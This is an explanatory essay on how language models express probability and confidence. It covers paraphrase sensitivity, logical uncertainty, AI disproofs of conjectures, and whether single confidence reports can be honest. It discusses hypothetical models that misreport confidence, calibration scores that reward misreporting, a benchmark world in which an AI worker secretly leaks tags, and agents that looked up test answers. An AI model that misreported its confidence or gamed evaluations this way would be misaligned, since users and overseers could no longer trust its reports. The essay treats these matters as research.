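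Li and colleagues looked for these patterns in language models. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, as the theory predicts for people, but Qwen's didn't show this pattern. The theory also predicts an unpacking effect, in which the probability rises when a list of the other two labels replaces "not X", but neither model showed it. Language models can therefore be as inconsistent as people without making the same mistakes, so methods for correcting people's judgments may not work on them.

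### Should the wording make a difference?

The usual argument for giving both wordings the same probability is that inconsistent probabilities lose money. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 50% in one wording and 60% in another, and will trade at those prices. Someone can buy a ticket from the forecaster for 50 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, then sell it back for 60 cents, making 10 cents whether or not the event happens. Consistency also matters to users who never bet, because whether they check a medical answer shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of words.

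On the other hand, a user's wording can be evidence about the answer. People may ask "Is it safe?" because a pharmacist has warned them or because they already feel ill. Suppose half of the pairs of medicines that users ask about interact. Users ask "Is it safe?" for 60% of the pairs that interact and 30% of those that don't, and "Do these interact?" for the rest. Then 67% of the pairs in "Is it safe?" questions interact, compared with 36% of those in "Do these interact?" questions.

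A model that gave 50% to every pair would be calibrated overall but not within each wording. Giving 67% for one wording and 36% for the other would make it calibrated within both and improve its Brier score. In ordinary use, then, calibration within groups can require a model to change its confidence with the wording.

If we asked about each pair in both wordings, the sensitive model would do worse. Half of the pairs would interact under either wording, so 67% would be too high and 36% too low. The wording is evidence only when it depends on something relevant to the answer, and in a paraphrase experiment the researchers choose the wording. The differences that Li and colleagues measured therefore can't be justified as inferences about real users. A model might still have learned them from real conversations, where they could be useful.

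The same point answers the betting argument. Once the trader has asked in both wordings, the forecaster has the same evidence about the event for both trades and should quote one price. It is reasonable to require a model to give the same confidence whenever its total evidence is the same, including its evidence about why someone chose those words. The user's wording can still matter, but a model that changes its confidence because of a misplaced comma would need some reason to treat the comma as evidence about the medicines.

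### Averaging over wordings

One remedy is to ask in several wordings and average the results. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, define a model's distribution of answers for the underlying question $c$ as

$$Q(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}Q(t_i),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are its possible wordings and $Q(t_i)$ is the distribution of answers to one of them. They tested this on trivia questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. Twelve samples from one wording separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 83.5%. With three samples from each of four wordings, it rose to 87.4%. New wordings added more information than extra samples of the old one, at no greater cost in samples. A higher AUROC doesn't show that the averaged confidence is calibrated.

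The formula assumes that every wording is equally likely, but somebody has to decide which wordings to include and how often, so the set of wordings is another reference class. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 after neutral wordings and 0.7 after worried ones. If three quarters of the paraphrases are neutral, the average is 0.85. If three quarters are worried, it is 0.75, and the user who checks answers below 0.8 would check this one.

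Averaging a model's forecasts across paraphrases doesn't necessarily make them consistent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives an event 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. If we average each forecast with the next, the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. To get the same number for every wording, we need to average over the same set of wordings each time.

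Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, call the corresponding condition *distributional closedness*. If $T(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of paraphrases that a program produces from $x$, then

$$T(\cdot\mid x')=T(\cdot\mid x)$$

for almost every paraphrase $x'$ of $x$. Real paraphrasing programs may not satisfy this, because small changes of meaning can accumulate. "Do these interact?" is close to "Is it safe to combine these?", which is close to "Should I take both?", but the last question also depends on whether the user needs the medicines. Being a good paraphrase isn't *transitive*: each step in a chain can be acceptable even when the first and last wordings ask different things.

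Averaging can also spoil calibration. In the four-statement example, the average confidence is 0.75 for both true statements and 0.25 for both false ones. The Brier score improves from 0.125 to 0.0625, but the model is now underconfident, since all the statements at 0.75 are true. This happens whenever two calibrated wordings disagree. If $m=(p+q)/2$ is the average, calibration of $p$ and $q$ implies

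$$\mathbb{E}[(y-m)\,m]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2]}{4}.$$

The left side would be zero if $m$ were calibrated, but the right side is positive unless the two confidences always agree, so $m$ is miscalibrated if they ever differ. We can correct this by recalibrating the averages on questions with known answers.

The measured confidence also depends on how we combine the results from different wordings. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) defines two measures for five wordings. Suppose four of them lead to the answer "Paris", with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the fifth leads to "Lyon". One measure adds up the confidences for Paris and divides by five, which gives 0.6. The other is the share of wordings that led to Paris, which is 0.8. Neither is necessarily the probability that Paris is correct.

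Xin and colleagues tested averaging as a way to produce sets of options that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Averaging Qwen3-8B's raw probabilities over six wordings made these sets less stable. The mean number of options that entered or left a set after rewording rose from 0.36 to 0.58, and the sets contained the correct answer only 86% of the time. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. Using the classifier's probabilities without averaging lowered the number of changed options to 0.20, and averaging them lowered it further to 0.17.

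Developers can also train a model to be consistent, as *RoParQ* and *Position* propose. They then don't have to ask each question several times, but the model could learn to give every question a similar confidence. Rewarding accurate probabilities as well as consistent ones would discourage this. Paleka and colleagues tried a related method that adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to make them consistent with one another. It made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

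If a service averages its probabilities over rewrites of a question and then recalibrates the result, "90%" beside an answer about two medicines means that about 90% of answers with that average were correct, for questions and rewrites like those in its test. Averaging may discard information in the user's own wording. A service could keep that information by using the original wording as a separate feature when it recalibrates. Two users who asked about the same medicines in different words might then properly see different numbers.

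## Intermediate confidence when the answer is already settled

Whether the two medicines interact doesn't depend on how a user words the question. Most questions that people ask a language model also have an answer that is already settled. A treaty either was signed in 1648 or wasn't, and a mathematical statement is true or false even if nobody has proved it. A historian who half remembers the treaty's date can still sensibly answer "70%", even though the chance that it dates from 1648 seems to be either 0 or 1.

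The historian's answer is easy to explain as a credence. The evidence fits some possible histories in which the treaty dates from 1648 and others in which it doesn't, and the historian divides a total probability of 1 among them. This explanation doesn't work for a theorem, because a theorem is true in every possible situation.

### Missing facts and missing computation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we can't predict. We might not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might know everything relevant but not have had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

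Someone can work out the digit by thought alone, but not how the coin landed. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Most real uncertainty combines logical uncertainty with missing information. The historian may lack a document, but may also have failed to notice that two known dates rule out every year except 1648.

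Language models have both kinds of uncertainty too. The models that Finlay and colleagues trained gave a confidence before and after reasoning. They received no new facts in between, so any difference between the two confidences came from computation.

### Why probability theory makes logical truths certain

If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is true in every situation in which $A$ is, so probability theory requires $P(A)\le P(B)$. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it is true in every possible situation, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". It follows that

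$$P(1+1=2)\le P(\varphi).$$

Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so $\varphi$ must have probability 0. Either way, 10% breaks the rules of probability, although it seems the obvious answer for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

The usual betting argument for the probability axioms has the same flaw. A bookmaker who knows the digit can take money from anyone who gives $\varphi$ a probability of 10%. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that, by this argument, people are irrational merely for not knowing a logical fact that the bookmaker knows.

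Real people fall short of certainty about logic, and no computer program could achieve it either because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Some philosophers still defend this certainty as an ideal, but it gives no guidance to someone who has to act before a proof is available.

### Hacking, Good and Garber

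Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that we replace logical possibility with personal possibility. A situation is possible for you until you know that it isn't, and you may know facts without having drawn all their consequences. You can then give $\varphi$ a probability of 10%, because you haven't yet ruled out any digit. List applied the same idea to a beginner who doesn't know that Orwell was Blair.

The statistician I. J. Good, who recognised the problem by 1950, accepted that probabilities can change through thought alone. He later applied this idea to chess, where the rules already determine who will win from a given position with perfect play, but players sensibly revise their probabilities as they examine more moves.

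Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal came from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But astronomers were already certain of the extra shift, and in standard probability theory, learning something you are already certain of can't change any probability.

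Garber's answer was that physicists had learned something else, namely that the theory implies the orbit. Garber treated this implication as a separate statement that could itself be uncertain. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.3, and expects it to imply the orbit with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. After Einstein's derivation, the theory's probability is

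$$\frac{0.3\times0.5}{0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.1}\approx0.68.$$

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, develops Garber's treatment and describes the puzzle as one of "new explanation of common knowledge".

All three proposals allow doubt about a logical truth, but none specifies how much. The 0.5 and the 0.1 in the example were arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar complaint about enforcing the rule $P(A)\le P(B)$ only after someone proves that $A$ implies $B$, because we still need a probability to use before the proof.

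### Is a 101-digit number prime?

Sometimes a frequency can supply the missing probability. By the prime number theorem, about one in every $\ln N$ whole numbers near $N$ is prime. For $N=10^{100}$, this is about one in 230, or 0.43%. Half of the numbers there are even and therefore not prime, so removing them doubles the frequency. Removing multiples of 3 then multiplies it by 3/2, and removing multiples of 5 multiplies it by 5/4.

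| What the reasoner has worked out | Numbers near $10^{100}$ in the reference class | Share that are prime |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number's approximate size | All | 0.43% |
| It is odd | Odd numbers | 0.87% |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | Numbers not divisible by 2 or 3 | 1.30% |
| It is also not divisible by 5 | Numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 1.63% |
| The result of a full test | The number itself | 0 or 100% |

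The last digits of $10^{100}+261$ and $10^{100}+267$ show that neither number is divisible by 2 or 5, and their digit sums, 10 and 16, show that neither is divisible by 3. Based on these checks alone, both should get a 1.63% probability of being prime. A full test shows that the first is composite and the second is prime. Someone who gave both numbers 1.63% made no reasoning error, and about 1.63% of numbers of about this size that pass the same checks are prime.

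If someone had drawn a number at random and hidden it, 0.43% would be an ordinary probability, because we wouldn't know which number it was. Learning that it is odd would give us a new fact. But once we can see all 101 digits, we have every relevant fact, and each check only works out a consequence of them. Standard probability theory then allows only 0 or 1, although the frequencies in the table are the same in both cases.

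Reichenbach's rule, to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, works unusually well here. With Alfred or a medical patient, we soon run out of similar cases, but every class here except the last contains vast numbers of integers, so the limit is computing time. Ruling out every other prime factor below one million raises the probability to about 11%, but someone with less time can reasonably stop at 1.63%.

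Some fast primality tests for large numbers make random picks, which adds a different kind of frequency. In each round, the Miller–Rabin test picks a number at random and uses it in a short calculation that may prove the large number composite. If the large number is composite, at most a quarter of the possible picks fail to prove it composite, so it passes ten rounds with a probability of less than one in a million. This is a frequency over random picks for one fixed number. To get the probability that the number is prime, we also need the 1.63% base rate. Bayes's rule then implies that at least 99.99% of the numbers in that class that pass ten rounds are prime.

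### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues sought a general method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or disproves them. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. The prices change daily, while a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems.

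*Traders* are computer programs that buy and sell shares. On day $n$, a trader may use the history of prices, but its computing time may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Possible gains and losses are those that result from valuing its shares under any assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would stop growing once the theorem was proved, and it would then gain 50 cents a day.

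The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader can exploit the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is called a *logical inductor*. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed repeats these steps every day:

1. Take the first $n$ traders from a list of all the permitted ones.
2. Limit how much each can lose, shrink the orders of traders further down the list, and combine all the orders into one.
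3. Search for prices at which the combined order can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever statements are true.
4. Use these as the day's prices.

The combined order can never gain more than

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$$

dollar in total. It always includes a fixed share of each trader's orders once that trader has joined, and the other traders' losses have a limit. If any one trader could gain without limit, the combined order would too, so no trader can.

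Step 3 works only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" is true and worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worthless otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. If it instead moves gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it doesn't trade.

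The criterion implies that the price of every statement settles at a limit, because a price that kept rising and falling would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. The limit is $1 for provable statements, $0 for disprovable ones, and somewhere in between for those the theory can't decide. Together, the limiting prices obey the probability axioms.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes an extremely long time to run. The market will learn to price "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1 by day $n$, long before the program finishes running. It will also learn to make the prices of the three separate outputs add up to about $1, even if it can't determine which output is right.

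If a sequence of statements contains no pattern that an efficient trader could use, their prices approach the fraction that are true. The statement "this digit is a 7" should therefore cost about 10 cents for an extremely distant digit of π until someone calculates that digit. Prime numbers are different because a computer can check fairly quickly whether an $n$-digit number is prime. The price of a statement such as "$10^n+267$ is prime" on day $n$ must therefore approach either zero or one dollar as $n$ grows.

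### Calibration and single statements

Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. If the fraction of true statements among those priced at about 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. But the fraction may never converge, as in an example from Garrabrant and colleagues where the first statement is about whether a certain distant digit of π is even, the next 10 are all about a second digit, the next 100 are about a third, and so on.

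If nobody can predict the digits, every statement should get 50%. But each new group makes up at least 90% of all the statements so far, and its members are all true or all false. So after each group, either at least 90% or at most 10% of the statements so far are true, and a reasoner who sensibly gave each one 50% will look very badly calibrated.

The criterion also allows any probability for a particular statement on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its probabilities on day 23 to zero. Dawid's theorem about successful forecasters has the same weakness, since changing any finite number of forecasts doesn't affect the result.

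We also can't avoid this by waiting for a guaranteed date, because no program can calculate, for every provable statement and every target below $1, a day after which the price will stay above the target. If a program could, we could decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof and checking whether the price was ever at or below a target after the calculated day. An unprovable statement would eventually fail this check, because its price settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every statement in a theory as rich as ordinary arithmetic.

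Garrabrant and colleagues show that a reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics without efficient traders being able to exploit it endlessly. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and their result doesn't help us decide whether 0.7 is the right confidence in a particular conjecture today.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A number near $10^{100}$ belongs to classes with known frequencies, but a suitable class for a famous conjecture is much harder to find. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture. They asked how much to raise it, but had no frequency on which to base an answer.

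The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, settled in 2026, is a useful test. It concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions $d$. A polyhedron's *diameter* is the most edges we may need to follow to get from one corner to another. Warren Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with $n$ sides always has a diameter of at most $n-d$. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% above that limit. His result left open the weaker polynomial conjecture, that some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ limits the diameter of every polyhedron.

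On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts notes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that it comes with a certificate from the proof-checking program Lean. Before this, some researchers in the field expected the conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false, but most "would not wager on either option".

One possible reference class is the conjectures Kalai posed for open online collaborations. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls posing the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which is about overlapping sets, for two such collaborations. OpenAI's release settled both, showing that the first is false and the second is true, but two cases are hardly enough to give a useful frequency.

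Well-known conjectures in geometry are another possible class. One is the unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in 2026, and OpenAI notes that it had generally been believed to be true. We could also count older conjectures of every kind, including the Jacobian conjecture, which took its current form in 1939. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how it was disproved in July 2026.

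The Jacobian conjecture implies that a certain kind of polynomial function never gives the same output for two different inputs. The counterexample, short enough for a social media post, gives the same output for $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. Anyone who had thought of the function in 1939 could have checked this by hand, so settling the conjecture required only computation.

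Even a long list of settled conjectures would be hard to use. Settled conjectures may differ from open ones, and surprising results get more attention. How often conjectures turn out to be true also depends on which side of a question mathematicians call the conjecture. If they had conjectured that some polyhedra have diameters that outgrow every polynomial, OpenAI's result would have proved the conjecture instead of disproving it.

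### Was earlier confidence mistaken?

Suppose that in 2025 one specialist gave the polynomial Hirsch conjecture a probability of 0.7 and another gave it 0.3. The conjecture is false, so their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09. The second specialist was closer to the truth, but might only have been guessing. If any distance from the truth makes a probability mistaken, then 0.3 was mistaken too, and so was the 1.63% for every number in that class.

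A more useful criticism would be that the first specialist overlooked an argument already known in 2025, or that far fewer than 70% of the statements they gave 0.7 turned out to be true. The disproof alone establishes neither, and refutes only a specialist who was certain that the conjecture was true.

Huiberts reports that the smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's disproof has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, so nobody would have found it by checking small cases. A specialist who grew more confident after studying many ordinary polyhedra may have reasoned well from misleading evidence.

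However, the 0.7 probability for the conjecture had weaker support than the 1.63% probability that a large number is prime. The 1.63% comes from the frequency of primes in a well-defined class of numbers. The 0.7 was a judgment about how the arguments compared, and another specialist could reasonably have reached a different number. We can't show whether the 0.7 was correct or mistaken.

### Questions with an exact probability

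Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, created questions for which we can make this judgment. They built three simulated worlds, about peer review, companies' credit risk and secret messages between AI systems. In each world, hidden factors completely determine the outcome. The model reads a short memo that reveals only some of these factors, so the same memo can go with different outcomes. Because the researchers chose the probability of every combination of factors, they can calculate the exact probability of an outcome given the memo:

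$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\frac{\text{probability of memo }x\text{ and outcome }1}{\text{probability of memo }x}.$$

In the secret-message world, an AI worker may leak a one-letter tag by putting it at a particular place in a 16-letter identifier. It does so half the time. Suppose a memo narrows the tag to $m$ possible letters, and the letter at that place is one of them. This always happens if the worker leaked the tag, and happens by accident with probability $m/26$ if it didn't. The exact probability of a leak is therefore

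$$\frac{1}{1+m/26}=\frac{26}{26+m}.$$

One memo contains the identifier bygo-uzdl-bvqu-hrjt and places the tag between a and h. For this type of report, the relevant letter is the 13th, h. The table shows how the exact probability would change if the memo included more information.

| What the memo reveals about the tag | Exact probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| It is between a and h | 76.5% |
| It is between e and h | 86.7% |
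| It is h | 96.3% |
| It is a letter other than h | 0% |

The worker either leaked the tag or didn't, but each of these figures is still exactly right for someone with that information, just as 1/2 was for the population made up of two halves that nobody could tell apart. The figures are exact only given a memo and the probabilities the researchers chose.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, half of them decision models such as Jev and half ordinary language models. The models didn't know the rules of each world, but saw 25 example memos with their outcomes. The researchers compared each model's probability $q$ with the exact probability $p$ using the average *KL divergence*:

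$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the model's probability equals the exact probability. If a model gives 50% when the exact probability is 20%, the divergence is 0.19.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. As the number of peer-review examples rose from 0 to 50, average divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model.

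These scores measure errors that calibration misses. A model that always gave the overall rate of leaks, 50%, would be perfectly calibrated, but its average divergence would be about 0.47 in this test, where memos narrow the tag to about four letters. Error estimates based on a finite sample of outcomes can also be too high. When Dai and colleagues estimated multicalibration error this way, even the exact probabilities seemed to have some error.

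In another test, the researchers gave AI agents access to the test answers and let them write prediction programs. Some programs looked up the answers and predicted every outcome correctly. But the agents' predictions were on average worse, when judged against the exact probabilities, than the best possible predictions from the memos alone, so matching the outcomes didn't make them good judgments of the evidence.

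For these questions, we can call a confidence mistaken without knowing the outcome. Someone who knew the rules and gave the first memo a 20% probability of a leak would be wrong, even if the worker turned out innocent. To judge the specialist's 0.7 the same way, we would need an agreed probability distribution over the conjectures that mathematicians might pose and the evidence they might find.

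## Whether a single report of confidence can be honest

If the specialist who gave the polynomial Hirsch conjecture a probability of 0.7 privately believed it was 0.3, we would normally call the report dishonest, which is a different fault from misjudging the evidence. A language model also reports its confidence one answer at a time, but it isn't obvious that a single report by a model can be honest or dishonest.

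Calibration can't settle whether a single report of confidence is honest. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 90 are correct, and 0.6 to another 100, of which 60 are correct. It then reports 0.6 instead of 0.9 for one of the correct answers in the first group.

| Reported confidence | Answers | Correct | Fraction correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99 | 89 | 0.899 | 0.030 |
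| 0.6 | 101 | 61 | 0.604 | 0.049 |

The fractions differ from the reported numbers by 0.001 and 0.004, less than a tenth of the sampling error. The model would have to misreport about 28 of its correct 0.9 answers in this way for the gap in the lower group to reach two standard errors. A longer test makes one altered report even harder to notice, and in an endless test it has no effect, as with Dawid's finitely many changed forecasts.

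The Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.1650 to 0.1658, because the answer was correct and 0.6 is further from 1 than 0.9. If the model had reported 0.6 instead of 0.9 for a wrong answer, its score would have improved. The score depends on whether the answer was correct, so it can't show whether the report was honest.

### Scores that reward misreporting

A calibration score can give forecasters a reason to misreport. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if forecasters approximately minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. They found that all existing calibration measures were far from truthful.

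Suppose a doctor thinks one patient has a 40% risk of a tumour and another, independently, has a 60% risk. The table compares two ways of reporting these risks, with expected scores calculated from the doctor's own probabilities.

| Reported risks | Expected calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

If the doctor reports an honest probability for each patient, each report is in its own group, so its error is its full distance from the outcome, 0 or 1. If the doctor reports 0.5 for both, the reports share a group, and their errors cancel if exactly one patient has a tumour. The doctor can therefore halve the expected calibration error by hiding a real difference between the patients.

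The Brier score favours the honest reports. But as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out, squared error isn't a satisfactory measure of calibration, since here it gives 0.24 even if the doctor's probabilities are exactly right. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that if we judge a forecaster by the worst result over all proper scoring rules, honest reporting may no longer be the best policy, even though each rule rewards honesty on its own. A truthful score also gives forecasters only an incentive to be honest, and can't show whether they were honest on a particular occasion.

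### Four accounts of an honest report

Whether the altered 0.6 was dishonest depends on what it was supposed to match, which is most naturally the model's own credence. If the model's credence in that answer was 0.9, the report was false, even though we couldn't tell from the record. If the model was less sure of that answer than of the others, 0.6 may have been honest.

On this account, a report of confidence is honest only if the model has a reasonably definite credence and the report expresses it, rather than matching it by luck. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) warns that calibration is "compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty", because a model could imitate a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Lying also requires an intention to mislead, so the model doesn't lie if a display program changes its 0.9 to 0.6, even though the user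 receives a false report.

Requiring an honest report's number to match what the evidence supports would confuse honesty with good judgment. It would count people who sincerely misjudge the evidence as dishonest, and a liar who happened to pick the right number as honest. The requirement is well defined in Dai and colleagues' simulated worlds, but most questions have no agreed way to calculate the right number.

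A third possibility is that a report is honest if it comes from a method with a good record. The altered report passes this test, because a method that misreports one answer in 200 still has a good record. If we object that the model used a different method for that answer, then that method's whole record is one case. We need a rule for deciding which cases belong to the same method, which is the reference class problem again.

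Finally, we could treat the number as a claim about a stated class of answers and a stated body of information. Whether the altered report is true then depends on how we define the class. If the class is "answers reported at 0.6", changing the report moves the answer into the class, and the claim that about 60% of the class is correct is still true. If the class is "answers for which the model calculated 0.6", the report is false, because this answer isn't in that class. The class must therefore be defined independently of the report. Even then, a speaker can mislead people with true claims by choosing a convenient class.

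The first account is closest to the ordinary meaning of honesty, but it depends on whether a language model has a credence to report.

### Is there one credence to report?

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) considers it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. It also doubts that the usual methods would measure those credences. A model draws its stated number partly at random, so it might have stated another. Asking many times reduces this problem, but the spread of answers depends on the temperature and other settings, which users can change without changing what the model believes. Token probabilities give the likelihood of each possible next piece of text, and it is unclear how to get from there to a degree of belief in a claim.

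An unsteady thermometer can still measure temperature if its readings stay close to the right value, so randomness in a model's reports doesn't settle whether they are honest. We need to know whether some state inside the model controls the number it reports.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that the confidence stated by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, depends on its internal activity just after it answers. They copied that activity from a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same point after a high-confidence answer. The model then stated a lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised its confidence. This activity occurs before the model reaches the request for a confidence rating, so the model seems to assess its answer without being asked.

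However, different measures of confidence often disagree. Kim and Kang note that earlier studies differed in how they ranked the quality of stated numbers, token probabilities and agreement among samples. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four measures through the same conversations, in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and the user then sent a follow-up message. One measure was a *probe*, a simple classifier that Tran trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its first answers were correct. The table shows the average change in each measure after the follow-up.

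| User's follow-up | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and suggests the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user simply asked again, the model stated a lower confidence while its token probabilities rose. Other models showed different patterns, but their measures disagreed too. Tran concludes that the measures can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That may be too strong, because inaccurate estimates of the same thing can disagree. But at least some of these measures must be poor guides to the model's credence, if it has one.

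In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement when models wrote out long reasoning. They compared how sure the wording sounded with several estimates of the model's confidence in the same text. The correlation was 0.63 for an estimate based on token probabilities but only 0.10 for one based on repeated sampling. They suggest that models "may not possess a single, estimator-independent uncertainty signal".

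A stated number might also reflect something other than a credence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without written reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numerical ratings, compared with 0.02 for calibrated token probabilities.

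Stated confidence could predict whether a model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, even if the number were an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence, its decisions are easy to predict from that confidence, but luck still affects whether an answer is right. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the model's decision but barely predicted correctness. If Kumaran is right, "0.9" may be a faithful report of how ready the model is to stand by its answer, but a poor report of the probability it assigns to the answer being correct.

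Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express it. In three families of small models, the researchers could predict both accuracy and stated confidence from internal activity, but the two predictions relied on almost unrelated patterns. The experiment shows that the models contain information about their own accuracy, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find it, so we can't assume that a model itself treats that information as a belief.

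Stated confidence seems to depend on a real internal state, at least in the models studied. It is much less clear that this state is a credence or corresponds to a single number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes both stated confidence and token probabilities as "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation".

### Experiments on faithful expression

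Most researchers avoid this difficulty by choosing one measure of internal confidence and checking whether the model's words match it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced the standard version of this check in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They reasoned that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives.

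Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, applied this idea to 16 models and ten sets of questions. They divided each response $R$ into assertions $A_1,\dots,A_N$ and calculated

$$F(R)=1-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is how decisive the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is roughly the share of 20 further responses that support the assertion. If a model states something flatly and 12 of the 20 responses support it, the score is 0.6.

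Unlike calibration, this measure can expose a single false report, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the model reports 0.6, but on the altered question, 18 of 20 further samples agree with its answer. If the long-run rate of agreement were 0.6, at least 18 samples would agree about 0.4% of the time. The report therefore doesn't match the model's consistency on that question. Whether it was dishonest depends on whether consistency is the right measure of the model's credence.

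The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five simple prompts for each set of questions. These averages give equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. One that always sounded exactly half sure would score about 0.75, better than any of the models, even though its wording would carry no information about individual answers. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the model's decisiveness also rises and falls with its confidence. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence across sets of questions and prompts was between −0.22 and 0.23.

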